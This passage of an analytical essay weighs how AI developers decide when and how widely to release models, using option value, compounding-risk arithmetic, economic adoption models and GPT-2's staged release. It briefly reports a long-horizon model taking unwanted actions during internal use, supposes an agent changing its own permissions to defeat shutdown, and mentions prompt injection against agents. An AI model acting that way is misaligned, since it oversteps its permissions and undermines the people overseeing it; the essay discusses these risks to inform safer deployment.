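A single company can also fix its own default settings. According to Venture in Security, Amazon took many years to make its online storage private by default, while customers kept exposing data by accident. Amazon did not need thousands of providers to agree to the change. When a weakness persists, it is worth checking whether someone could remove it but has chosen not to.

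### Learning through gradual deployment

OpenAI has argued that wide use of today's systems is how developers learn to make the next ones safe. In March 2025, its *How we think about safety and alignment* described the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most work, as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The company had previously expected AGI to arrive in a single moment. If progress is gradual instead, each system resembles the last, so developers can learn from real use and society has time to adapt.

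OpenAI contrasted this approach with its treatment of GPT-2, a text generator it announced in 2019 but did not fully release at first because it feared misuse. It later considered that caution disproportionate to the model's power. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at the company, disagreed. According to Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, so the launch was an early case of gradual deployment. His account suggests that a developer can be cautious and still learn from use if it widens access in steps.

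The best evidence for learning from use comes from a failure inside OpenAI. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for a long time, which gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, and began to monitor the whole sequence of its actions. It then restored limited access. The company reports that when the model did better on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use.

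OpenAI concluded that gradual deployment works, and the case shows that use can reveal problems that tests miss. But OpenAI learned this while only a small number of its own staff were using the model, and it could switch the model off. If it had found the same problem after releasing the weights, it could have improved the next model, but the faulty one would have stayed in circulation. The case supports starting with a deployment the developer can reverse, and gives little reason to release a model to everyone at the start.

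To learn from use, people must also notice the failure and have time to apply the lesson before the next release. Criminals do not report how a model helped them, so a developer may hear about misuse late or never. If models improve faster than the developer can investigate incidents, it will be learning about systems it has already replaced.

Some surprises do serious harm even when they teach a great deal. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls Castle Bravo, a US test of a thermonuclear bomb in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium that they had thought inert took part in the reaction. The fallout killed a disputed number of people and seriously exposed more than a thousand others. The designers corrected their calculations, but that did not justify the deaths. Gradual deployment works best if each step is small enough that a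 result two and a half times the prediction would still be tolerable.

### Whether slow adoption leaves more chances

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have many chances to correct its mistakes because important technologies spread slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. A model can improve overnight, but a hospital or factory still has to reorganise its work around it. Factory owners took about 40 years to get large gains from electricity because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

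Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Where errors are dangerous, organisations often prefer decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of future systems, which would have to prove reliable at minor tasks before anyone gave them important ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, the owner would stop using it long before anyone gave it control of a factory.

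In one of their examples, a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already recognised the illness. Use in hospitals exposed the error, so the health system could correct it and other developers could learn from it, but this came too late for the patients whose cases the tool had missed.

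Slow adoption is a good reason to expect several chances to correct a mistake in hospitals and other regulated fields. It is a weaker reason in software, where He and colleagues found that output at one company roughly doubled in little more than a year while human review declined. The 2024 figures for working hours also predate the spread of agents. Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from attackers, who can download a model and use it the same day.

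Kapoor and Narayanan concede the point about attackers in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their case for calm about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more, and on how well society can absorb harm. They point out that for years automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws. The tools were free to anyone, and defenders came to use them routinely.

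Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such transitions can be painful. When worms first spread across the internet, attackers briefly had a large advantage, and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. This time, they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They estimate that restrictions can delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models are so close behind. They think governments should use those months to strengthen defences, and that pre-release testing could give defenders more time.

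This narrows Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with people who think there are few chances to undo a mistake. Both sides can support a short delay if defenders make use of it. They still disagree about failures that no amount of resilience could absorb. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative and expect ordinary safeguards to limit it, whereas Yudkowsky expects a superintelligent system to defeat those safeguards.

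Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, as worms once did with Microsoft Windows. They use this to argue against limiting powerful AI to a few companies. It also supports part of the few-chances argument, because it is an equally good reason to examine a model's weaknesses before thousands of products depend on it.

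### When security arrives late anyway

Security specialists have another reason to doubt that developers can get everything right first. In *AI Security will be Bolted On*, Grossman (2026) argues that nobody can defend against an attack that nobody has thought of. When programmers first connected databases to websites, they did not know about SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form. Researchers discovered this and hundreds of other techniques later, often after the technology was in wide use. Experts still find flaws in encryption methods years after official approval. Grossman writes for a security company, but the history is accurate.

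He concludes that companies should spend less on theoretical risks and adapt quickly to what attackers actually do. For AI, this means closely restricting and monitoring where a system can act, reach sensitive data or trigger other systems.

His argument refutes the idea that a developer could make a system permanently secure before release, but it does not justify leaving out protections against known attacks. Prompt injection is one such attack, so an organisation that gives an agent access to its payments can restrict that access from the first day.

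Grossman's reasoning supports a different kind of preparation for unknown attacks. To adapt quickly, an organisation needs activity logs, permissions it can revoke, a way to install updates, and staff with the authority to stop the system. These are hard to add during an incident. Collingridge similarly concluded that, because people cannot foresee every harm from technology in general, they should prefer choices whose errors are quick and easy to correct.

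The means of correction can fail too. Yudkowsky describes how NASA lost contact with its Viking 1 lander in 1982, after six years on Mars. Engineers sent it new software to preserve its battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna at the orbiter. The lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. An AI developer that relies on a shutdown procedure should therefore test it under bad conditions, such as when the agent has changed its own permissions or the staff who usually respond are away. The developer should also have a second shutdown method that does not depend on the first.

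### Whether holding back produces a larger jump

If a developer withholds its models for too long, the public may face several advances at once. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which OpenAI says it is an advantage for safety that AI models have become more useful steadily, because people can adapt as they go. A hospital that has dealt with three generations of gradually improving phishing emails, for example, is probably better able to cope with the fourth than one that hasn't seen the earlier ones.

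Skipping releases makes the jumps in capability larger, but delaying every release by the same amount does not. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months, each one step more capable than the last. If it releases every model six weeks late, the public still gets one step every four months. If it withholds three models and releases the fourth, the public gets four steps at once.

Defenders may face a smaller jump than everyone else if they can use the withheld models. The developer can also publish what it has learned so that organisations know what to prepare for. Secrecy is the worst case, because the developer's staff get to know the new abilities while nobody outside prepares for them. Containment could also fail while the developer is using the models internally.

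A rival can also end the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if restrictions are the main defence, one breakthrough that makes powerful models cheap to train could undo them, and the damage would be greater because society had not prepared. This is a serious objection to relying on restrictions alone, but releasing the model immediately would leave defenders no better prepared. A developer that asks for more time should be able to say what work defenders will finish during the delay.

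### How small risks add up

A risk that looks acceptable for one release can become large over many. If each release has a chance p of causing an irrecoverable failure, and the releases are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in n releases is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each release carries a 2% chance of a mistake that can't be undone, the chance of at least one such mistake is 9.6% after five releases, 33% after 20 and 64% after 50. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has the records to calculate the true figure. The results also change a great deal if the risks of different releases are related or change over time.

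| Assumption about 20 releases | Chance of at least one irrecoverable failure |
|---|---|
| Each has an independent 2% risk | 33% |
| There is a 2% chance that all share a flaw that would be fatal at the first release, and otherwise no risk | 2% |
| There is a 10% chance that each has a 20% risk, and otherwise no risk | 10% |
| The risk starts at 2% and falls by a fifth with each release | 9% |
| The risk starts at 2% and rises by a tenth with each release | 70% |

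The second row describes a risk that comes from ignorance of a single fact. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Either it was on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why they call catastrophic misalignment speculative, because research might show that the true risk is zero. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove the uncertainty because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet. Risks of this second kind add up as long as people keep taking them.

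Most AI risks probably combine the two. Releases share training methods and safeguards, so a flaw in one may be present in the next, but each is also exposed to new attackers and new uses. When the risks are related, a safe release is evidence that later ones will be safe too. In the third row, the chance that the releases are dangerous starts at 10% and drops to about 0.1% after 20 safe ones.

That reassurance depends on the next system being like the previous ones. If a flaw appears only above a certain level of ability, 20 safe releases below that level provide almost no evidence about the first one above it. This is a statistical version of Yudkowsky's concern, so a developer should not treat a good record with weaker models as proof that a much stronger one is safe.

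In the most hopeful case, developers learn enough from each release to cut the next one's risk by a fifth, and the total risk stays below 10% however many releases follow. OpenAI's argument for gradual deployment depends on something like this being true. If capability grows faster than safeguards improve, the risk of each release rises instead, and in the last row the twentieth release alone has a risk of about 12%.

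To keep the total risk below 5% across 20 independent releases, each release's risk would have to be below about 0.26%. A developer could not establish that from a record of safe releases, because ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 1,200 comparable releases without a failure. The developer would need other evidence, such as tests showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability. According to Zhang, Anthropic warned in February 2026 that such tests might soon be unable to rule out the next level of danger.

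When nobody can prove that the risk per release is that low, developers can reduce the number of releases that carry it. Suppose a developer makes 15 of the 20 releases in a form it can withdraw before a failure becomes irrecoverable. Only the other five carry the 2% risk, and the chance of at least one irrecoverable failure falls from 33% to about 10%.

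## Putting benefits and risks on one scale

A developer that has estimated a deployment's benefits, its added risk and the chance of undoing a mistake still has to turn these estimates into a decision. There are several rules for doing this, and they can lead to opposite decisions from the same estimates.

Suppose a new system would be worth $100 million to its users in the first six weeks and a total of $900 million after that. There is a 20% chance that the defences will fail. If they do, users still get their benefit, but attackers cause a loss of $3 billion.

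### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. If the developer deploys the system now and cannot recall it, the expected value is

10 + 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 40

A developer choosing between deploying now and never deploying would therefore go ahead.

To use this rule, the developer needs to estimate the probability and size of every important outcome, with all the sizes in the same unit. The unit is usually money, so someone has to put a price on deaths. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a typical American figure of around $10 million for a 40-year-old. Economists infer such figures from what people will pay to avoid a small risk. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying implicitly values their life at $10 million. At that price, 60 deaths caused by delaying a diagnostic model for six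 weeks would count as $600 million. But the same person would not agree to die for $10 million, so the figure becomes unreliable when the risk to each person is large.

Expected value suits decisions that an organisation makes often and whose losses it can absorb, because the good and bad results will roughly average out. It is less reliable for a rare disaster whose probability nobody knows well. If the chance of failure in the example were 35% instead of 20%, the expected value would be −5, so an assessor who cannot tell 20% from 35% does not know whether the deployment is worthwhile. The rule also misleads people who leave out an option, such as the developer's option to wait in this example.

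### What waiting is worth

If the developer waits one period and learns whether the defences will hold, it can deploy the system only if they will. The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 90 = 72, compared with 40 for deploying immediately. Users lose the first period's benefit of 10, but the developer avoids a 20% chance of a deployment that would bring 90 in benefits and 300 in losses. Avoiding that chance is worth 0.2 × (300 − 90) = 42, so the net gain from waiting is 32.

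Being able to recall the system changes the answer. Suppose the developer can withdraw a failed system after one period, by which time attackers have caused a loss of 30. Deploying now would then give 10 + 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 30 = 76.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deploy now and withdraw the system if the defences fail | 76 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and deploy only if the defences will hold | 72 |
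| Deploy now with no recall | 40 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and deploy anyway | 30 |

Deploying with a recall comes out best because users get the first 10 while the developer learns the truth from use. If attackers could cause a loss of more than 50 before the recall, waiting would again be better, since a 20% chance of losing 50 offsets the benefit of 10.

Waiting is useful only if the developer might learn something, because if it learns nothing, it faces the same decision a period later with 10 less to gain. Learning the truth adds 42 and waiting subtracts 10, so waiting is better than an irreversible deployment only if the chance of learning exceeds 10/42, or about 24%.

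The same figure applies to a test that detects 24% of bad defences and never rejects good ones. A test that raises false alarms has to detect more. If it catches half of bad defences but also rejects a fifth of good ones, the detections gain 21, but abandoning good deployments loses 14.4. The net gain of 6.6 is less than the 10 that users lose by waiting.

The decision depends mainly on whether the developer can recall the system and what the developer would learn by waiting, and less on the size of the benefit. If the later benefit doubles to 180, the four choices stay in the same order.

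The option to wait also lowers the risk a developer should accept. If the system cannot be recalled, a developer that ignores this option would deploy at any chance of failure below 33%. A developer that can wait to learn whether the system would fail should wait if that chance is above about 4.8%. Between these figures, deploying immediately has a positive expected value, but waiting has a higher one.

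This reasoning comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value was uncertain. People can build on preserved land later, but they cannot restore the original wilderness. Arrow and Fisher showed that irreversible development should therefore require more than a positive expected value, even if the decision-maker does not mind risk. Economists call the value of what can be learned by keeping the choice open quasi-option value, which is 42 in the example.

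Claude Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose irreversible projects too often. In the AI example, such a planner would treat a 20% chance of losing 300 as a certain loss of 60, and would see nothing to learn by waiting.

To estimate option value, a developer has to know what it might learn by waiting, when it would learn it, and whether that would change its decision. The method suits deployments that nobody can reverse, such as an open-weight release, when useful tests are still under way. The estimate can be misleading if the developer assumes that every delay will be informative or that its choice will stay open. If a rival releases an equivalent model during the delay, many of the attacks the delay was meant to prevent may happen anyway. A developer could also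 find a new reason to wait each time a delay ends, so it should state in advance which results would lead it to deploy.

### Limits, precautions and worst cases

A developer can instead set a fixed limit on risk and refuse any deployment that exceeds it, however large the benefit. Which deployments this rules out depends on the losses the limit counts as well as the probability it allows. If the limit is a 1% chance of losing more than 100, the system in the example exceeds it when the developer cannot recall the system, but not when a recall keeps the loss to 30. A limit of a 1% chance of any failure would rule out both deployments.

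A safety margin makes the limit stricter in case the estimate is wrong. If the true risk could be five times the estimate, the developer would require an estimated chance below 0.2%.

A fixed limit requires an estimate of the risk but not of the benefit. It suits losses that are too large to put a value on, and organisations whose staff have reasons to exaggerate the benefits. Developers' capability thresholds work roughly this way. But the limit would block a system whose later benefit was 900, even though people would gain more than they would lose if its defences failed. And a limit on each release does not stop small risks from adding up over many releases.

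Another rule is to keep reducing the risk until further reductions cost too much. Suppose the developer in the example can add three safeguards:

| Safeguard | Cost | Chance of failure | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Falls from 20% to 10% | 30 |
| B | 5 | Falls from 10% to 8% | 6 |
| C | 10 | Falls from 8% to 7% | 3 |

A developer that simply compared costs with savings would add A and B. British safety law is stricter. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Whether a cost of 10 is grossly disproportionate to a saving of 3 is a matter of judgement.

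This rule requires a list of available safeguards with their costs and effects. It helps once an organisation has good reason to deploy, but it does not show whether to deploy at all. Safeguards A and B leave an 8% chance of failure, which is above the 4.8% threshold at which waiting to learn the truth becomes better than an irreversible deployment. The rule can also lead an organisation to accept a high residual risk because today's safeguards are expensive, even if cheaper ones are a few months away.

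When nobody can justify a probability estimate, some decision-makers compare the worst outcome of each choice and pick the least bad. They need a list of possible outcomes, but not their probabilities. In the example, the worst outcome is −200 for an irreversible deployment, −20 for a deployment that can be recalled, and 0 for waiting and learning. A developer using this rule would therefore wait, even if it could recall the system.

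This approach suits ruinous losses that people can avoid while giving up little, but it can make decision-makers far too cautious. Waiting and never deploying both have a worst outcome of 0, so the rule ranks them equally, although waiting is worth 72 on average. The ranking also depends on which disasters people imagine. If someone suggests that an epidemic might break out during the delay and that only this system could stop it, waiting may have the worst outcome.

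A milder version, minimax regret, compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight. If the developer can recall the system, it could end up 20 worse off by deploying than by waiting, or 10 worse off by waiting than by deploying. Waiting is still the better choice under this rule, but by a much smaller margin.

Before giving up on probabilities, an assessor can work out how high the chance of failure would have to be to change the decision. If nobody involved thinks the chance is below 4.8%, they can agree to delay an irreversible deployment without settling on an exact number.

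A regulator can plan for the worst case without banning a technology. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a regulator that does not know how developers will learn about a technology. Developers often disagree with the regulator about how far to go, so they have little reason to report their beliefs honestly. The regulator gets the best guaranteed result by combining a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test a new product within set limits.

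The rules that choose between deploying and waiting give these answers in the example:

| Rule | No recall | Recall at a loss of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, ignoring the option to wait | Deploy | Deploy |
| Expected value, with the option to wait and learn the truth | Wait | Deploy |
| At most a 1% chance of losing more than 100 | Wait | Deployment allowed |
| Least bad worst outcome | Wait | Wait |

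Comparing the expected values of the options, including waiting, is the best general method because it uses the most information. A fixed limit is a sensible addition where a mistake could be catastrophic, since it protects people if the estimates are overconfident.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have built models of AI adoption that lead to opposite advice about how quickly to proceed, largely because the models rest on different assumptions about how people learn of AI's dangers.

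In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, each sector that has adopted it might be unable to switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's capability.

People become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. If μ is the chance that the technology is disastrous and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would occur if it is, μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ). For example, if μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.1, μ falls to 8.4% after ten years without a disaster.

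A sector should adopt the technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. η is the chance of being unable to switch back, δ is the damage per unit of quality, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The terms in square brackets are the old technology's lost output and the lasting damage that exceeds the new technology's output.

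Suppose a sector produces 100 a year with the old technology and 110 with the new one. If a disaster happens, the new technology would cause 220 of damage a year, and the sector has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. λ is again 0.1, the discount rate is 5%, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. The sector should adopt the new technology once μ is below 2.3% if that technology grows by 3% a year, but should wait until μ is below 1.4% if it grows by 4%.

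Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a more promising technology can justify slower adoption. The possible damage grows with the technology's capability, and faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay matters less. But faster growth also widens the new technology's lead over the old one, which can speed up adoption in the short run.

Gradual adoption is best in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because people learn about the danger over time, no matter how few sectors use the technology. They think this assumption is reasonable because people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. They describe the work as a first attempt whose conclusions depend on its assumptions.

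*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only by using AI. In its two-period model, AI brings a benefit b per unit of use in each period, and if it turns out to be harmful, it also does damage d, which is greater than b. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to notice the harm before the second.

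If people can stop using AI once they find that it is harmful, full adoption is best as long as the chance of harm μ satisfies

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where δ is now the weight on the second period. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the cut-off is 39%. In a single period with nothing to learn, it would be only 25%. People accept an expected loss at first because they can keep using AI if it is safe and stop if it isn't.

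If they can never stop, full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is below 15%. At 20%, they should start with about 69% of possible uses. At 27%, they should still start with about 45% of uses because of what they would learn, even though AI would do more harm than good on average in the first period. Above about 29%, they should not start. These figures come from maximising Gans's payoff directly, because some formulas in his January 2024 manuscript do not match it.

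The two models correspond to different rows of the earlier example. If the developer learns the truth by waiting, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, waiting is worth 72. If it can learn only from use, as Gans assumes, waiting is worth 30, and deploying immediately is better even if the system cannot be recalled.

A small trial can be better still. Suppose the developer deploys to a tenth of users for one period, learns whether the defences hold, and deploys to everyone else only if they do. If every benefit and loss is a tenth as large in the trial, this plan is worth 68.8, compared with 40 for deploying to everyone at the start, even if the developer cannot withdraw the system from the trial users. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments over a pause while people can still limit the damage. But losses do not always shrink with the number of users. If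 one trial user copies and publishes a dangerous model, the trial could cause the entire loss of 300.

Gans's assumption fits some harms better than others. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples of harms that are hard to assess outside real use. Evaluators can measure much of a model's hacking ability without releasing it, so the case for waiting is stronger for hacking risks. But some security problems appear only in use, as OpenAI found when it gave its own staff limited access to a model built for long tasks.

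### How much extinction risk the models accept

Jones asks how long society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In his main example, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should continue as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. Another year of AI then costs 1% × 6 = 6% and brings 10%, so it is worth having. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further growth, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

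How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v = 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Consumption then has to grow about 55-fold before v reaches 10. When γ is 2, v = 7c − 1, and consumption has to grow by only 57%.

| Curvature γ | Years of AI use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
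|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, another year brings a loss of 12% and a gain of only 10%, so society should never start, for any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures. His results are better evidence of how much the answer depends on values and uncertain inputs than of how much risk is acceptable.

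In a second version of the model, society faces the risk of extinction only once, when it adopts AI. If γ is 2 and AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise this only to 7.1%, because the wellbeing people get from consumption has a ceiling when γ is above 1. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%. That ceiling doesn't limit the benefit of longer lives, and people can compare the added years directly with the years that extinction would take away.

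Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds his whole analysis on longer lives. He supposes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it then increases life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the cut-off would be 33%.

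Diminishing returns matter much less here than in Jones's first model. If people valued a life by the square root of its length, the 97% cut-off would only fall to 83%, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. The crucial assumption is that superintelligence would deliver those years.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while researchers make the system safer. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

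where p₀ is the risk of extinction if people launch it today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, they should launch immediately.

If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because after that another year of waiting would lose more through ordinary deaths than it would gain through extra safety work. If the risk fell by 50% a year, it would be best to wait until it was about 3%.

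A more detailed version assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives an example where the system already exists and the risk at first falls at a rate of 70% a year. The best pause in this example is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5% and 1.3 years if it is 20%. Bostrom also finds that the best plan depends on test results. Testing shortened the average wait by about two years in one scenario and lengthened it by more than a year in another, but improved the expected outcome in all eight scenarios.

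He also warns that a pause can backfire. If it comes too early, people may be less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. Work may also move to less careful developers, or computing power may accumulate and cause a larger jump when the pause ends. He considers it less risky for a leading developer to use up its own lead by pausing, because that pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up.

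Bostrom's conclusions allow more risk than most of Jones's, partly because he assumes a much larger gain in lifespan. He also counts only people who are alive now, though a reply that appears to be his, in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says he would not argue that this is the correct stance. Including future generations can greatly reduce the acceptable risk. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people give the distant future more weight, provided that AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk, because future people would live longer too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

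Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, but these deaths are a reason to release an ordinary model early only if delaying it would postpone the medical advances he describes.

### Who gains and who bears the loss

A deployment can have a positive total value and still be unfair. Suppose that in the example with no recall, the system's users get the benefit of 100 and other people bear the expected loss of 60. The total is still 40, but the other people get none of the benefit. Some economists would accept the deployment because the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Here, users could pay a premium of 60 to insure everyone else and keep 40. But the insurance helps the people who are harmed only if somebody arranges it.

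Whoever decides may also bear little of the loss. If the developer collects the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the damage, deploying now is worth 94 to it, while waiting to learn whether the defences will fail is worth 84. Even if it waited and learned that they would fail, it would still deploy, because it would gain 90 and lose only 30. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a risky technology too quickly when they do not bear all the damage it does. They show that a separate tax for each sector could correct this. If a government cannot vary the tax by sector, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

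Making developers liable for the full loss would also help, but a company cannot pay more than it has. If this developer could pay at most 100, its expected cost would be 20 instead of 60. Deploying immediately would be worth 80 to the developer, and waiting would be worth 72, so it would still deploy too soon.

Adding up money also treats a loss of $100 as equally bad for everyone, although it hurts a poor person more. If each unit of loss matters twice as much to the people who bear it as each unit of benefit does to the users, the total becomes 100 − 2 × 60 = −20. Any weight on losses above about 1.7 makes the total negative.

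Giving priority to people who are worse off can favour speed over caution. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch. Jones's model supports this for poorer people. With γ at 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 2%, an American with average consumption should want no AI-driven growth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept about 5.4 years of it, with a total risk of about 10%, if their own consumption also grows by 10% a year.

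That condition is doubtful for many deployments. A hospital with old software may be badly exposed to attacks, while its patients may get little from the model that made those attacks easier. Anyone who argues for speed on behalf of poor or ill people should therefore show that those people would share in the benefit.

People also have more right to take risks with their own lives than with the lives of others. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. A patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take greater risks than would be rational for humanity. A decision-maker's willingness to share the danger is therefore poor evidence that the danger is acceptable for everyone else.

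Delay can be unfair too, since nobody normally compensates the family of a patient who would have lived with a better diagnosis. If the people who would lose most from a delay can use the system safely, giving them early access is fairer than making everyone wait.

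## Deciding who gets access first, and for how long

A developer that gives some people early access to a model has to decide who they are and when everyone else can have it. It also has to decide what form the model takes at each stage and which safeguards apply.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in steps in 2019. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that the company feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts. It published four versions over nine months:

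| Month in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Anyone could download each version of GPT-2, but OpenAI could study the weaker ones before it published the strongest. It also gave the full model to four research organisations in advance. Researchers at Cornell, one of the four, asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10, and the average rose from 6.07 for the second version to 6.72 for the third and 6.91 for the last. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Another of the four, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

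It is doubtful that delaying GPT-2's full release protected anyone. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies, and others released larger models before the final stage of the release. The Decoder reported that Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not very useful because the work was easy to replicate, although it might set a precedent. The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the model was too weak to be worth misusing.

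OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by size, making each version available to everyone at once. In 2026, developers instead gave selected users access first. Two researchers' models from that year are meant to estimate the value of such a head start.

### A race between patches and attacks

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, treat the release of a new model as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond to it. The developer commits to a window, set in weeks, during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. After that, both have the new model. The developer can also set the window to zero, which is a public release, or withhold the model from both sides throughout.

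The defender and attacker then race to fix or exploit the same software flaws. Each can attempt one step a week on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, either directly or by working backwards from the patch, and write an exploit. It can then attack every week, and each attack does damage in proportion to the share of machines that still lack the patch.

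A better model raises the chance that a step succeeds in a given week. If that chance is κ, the step takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the attacker has a 31% chance of finding the flaw and a 26% chance of writing the exploit, so it needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks

The defender has the same 31% chance of finding the flaw, a 31% chance of writing the patch and a 37% chance of testing it successfully. Shipping takes another week, so the defender needs

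1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks

An attacker with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs 11.7 weeks, and on average the defender ships the patch first. These averages are for a single flaw and don't account for the attacker working backwards from the patch.

The developer chooses the window that gives it the highest payoff:

payoff = defender's welfare − cost of delay per week × weeks withheld from the attacker

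The defender's welfare is a negative number, made up of the damage from attacks and a small cost for each step the defender attempts.

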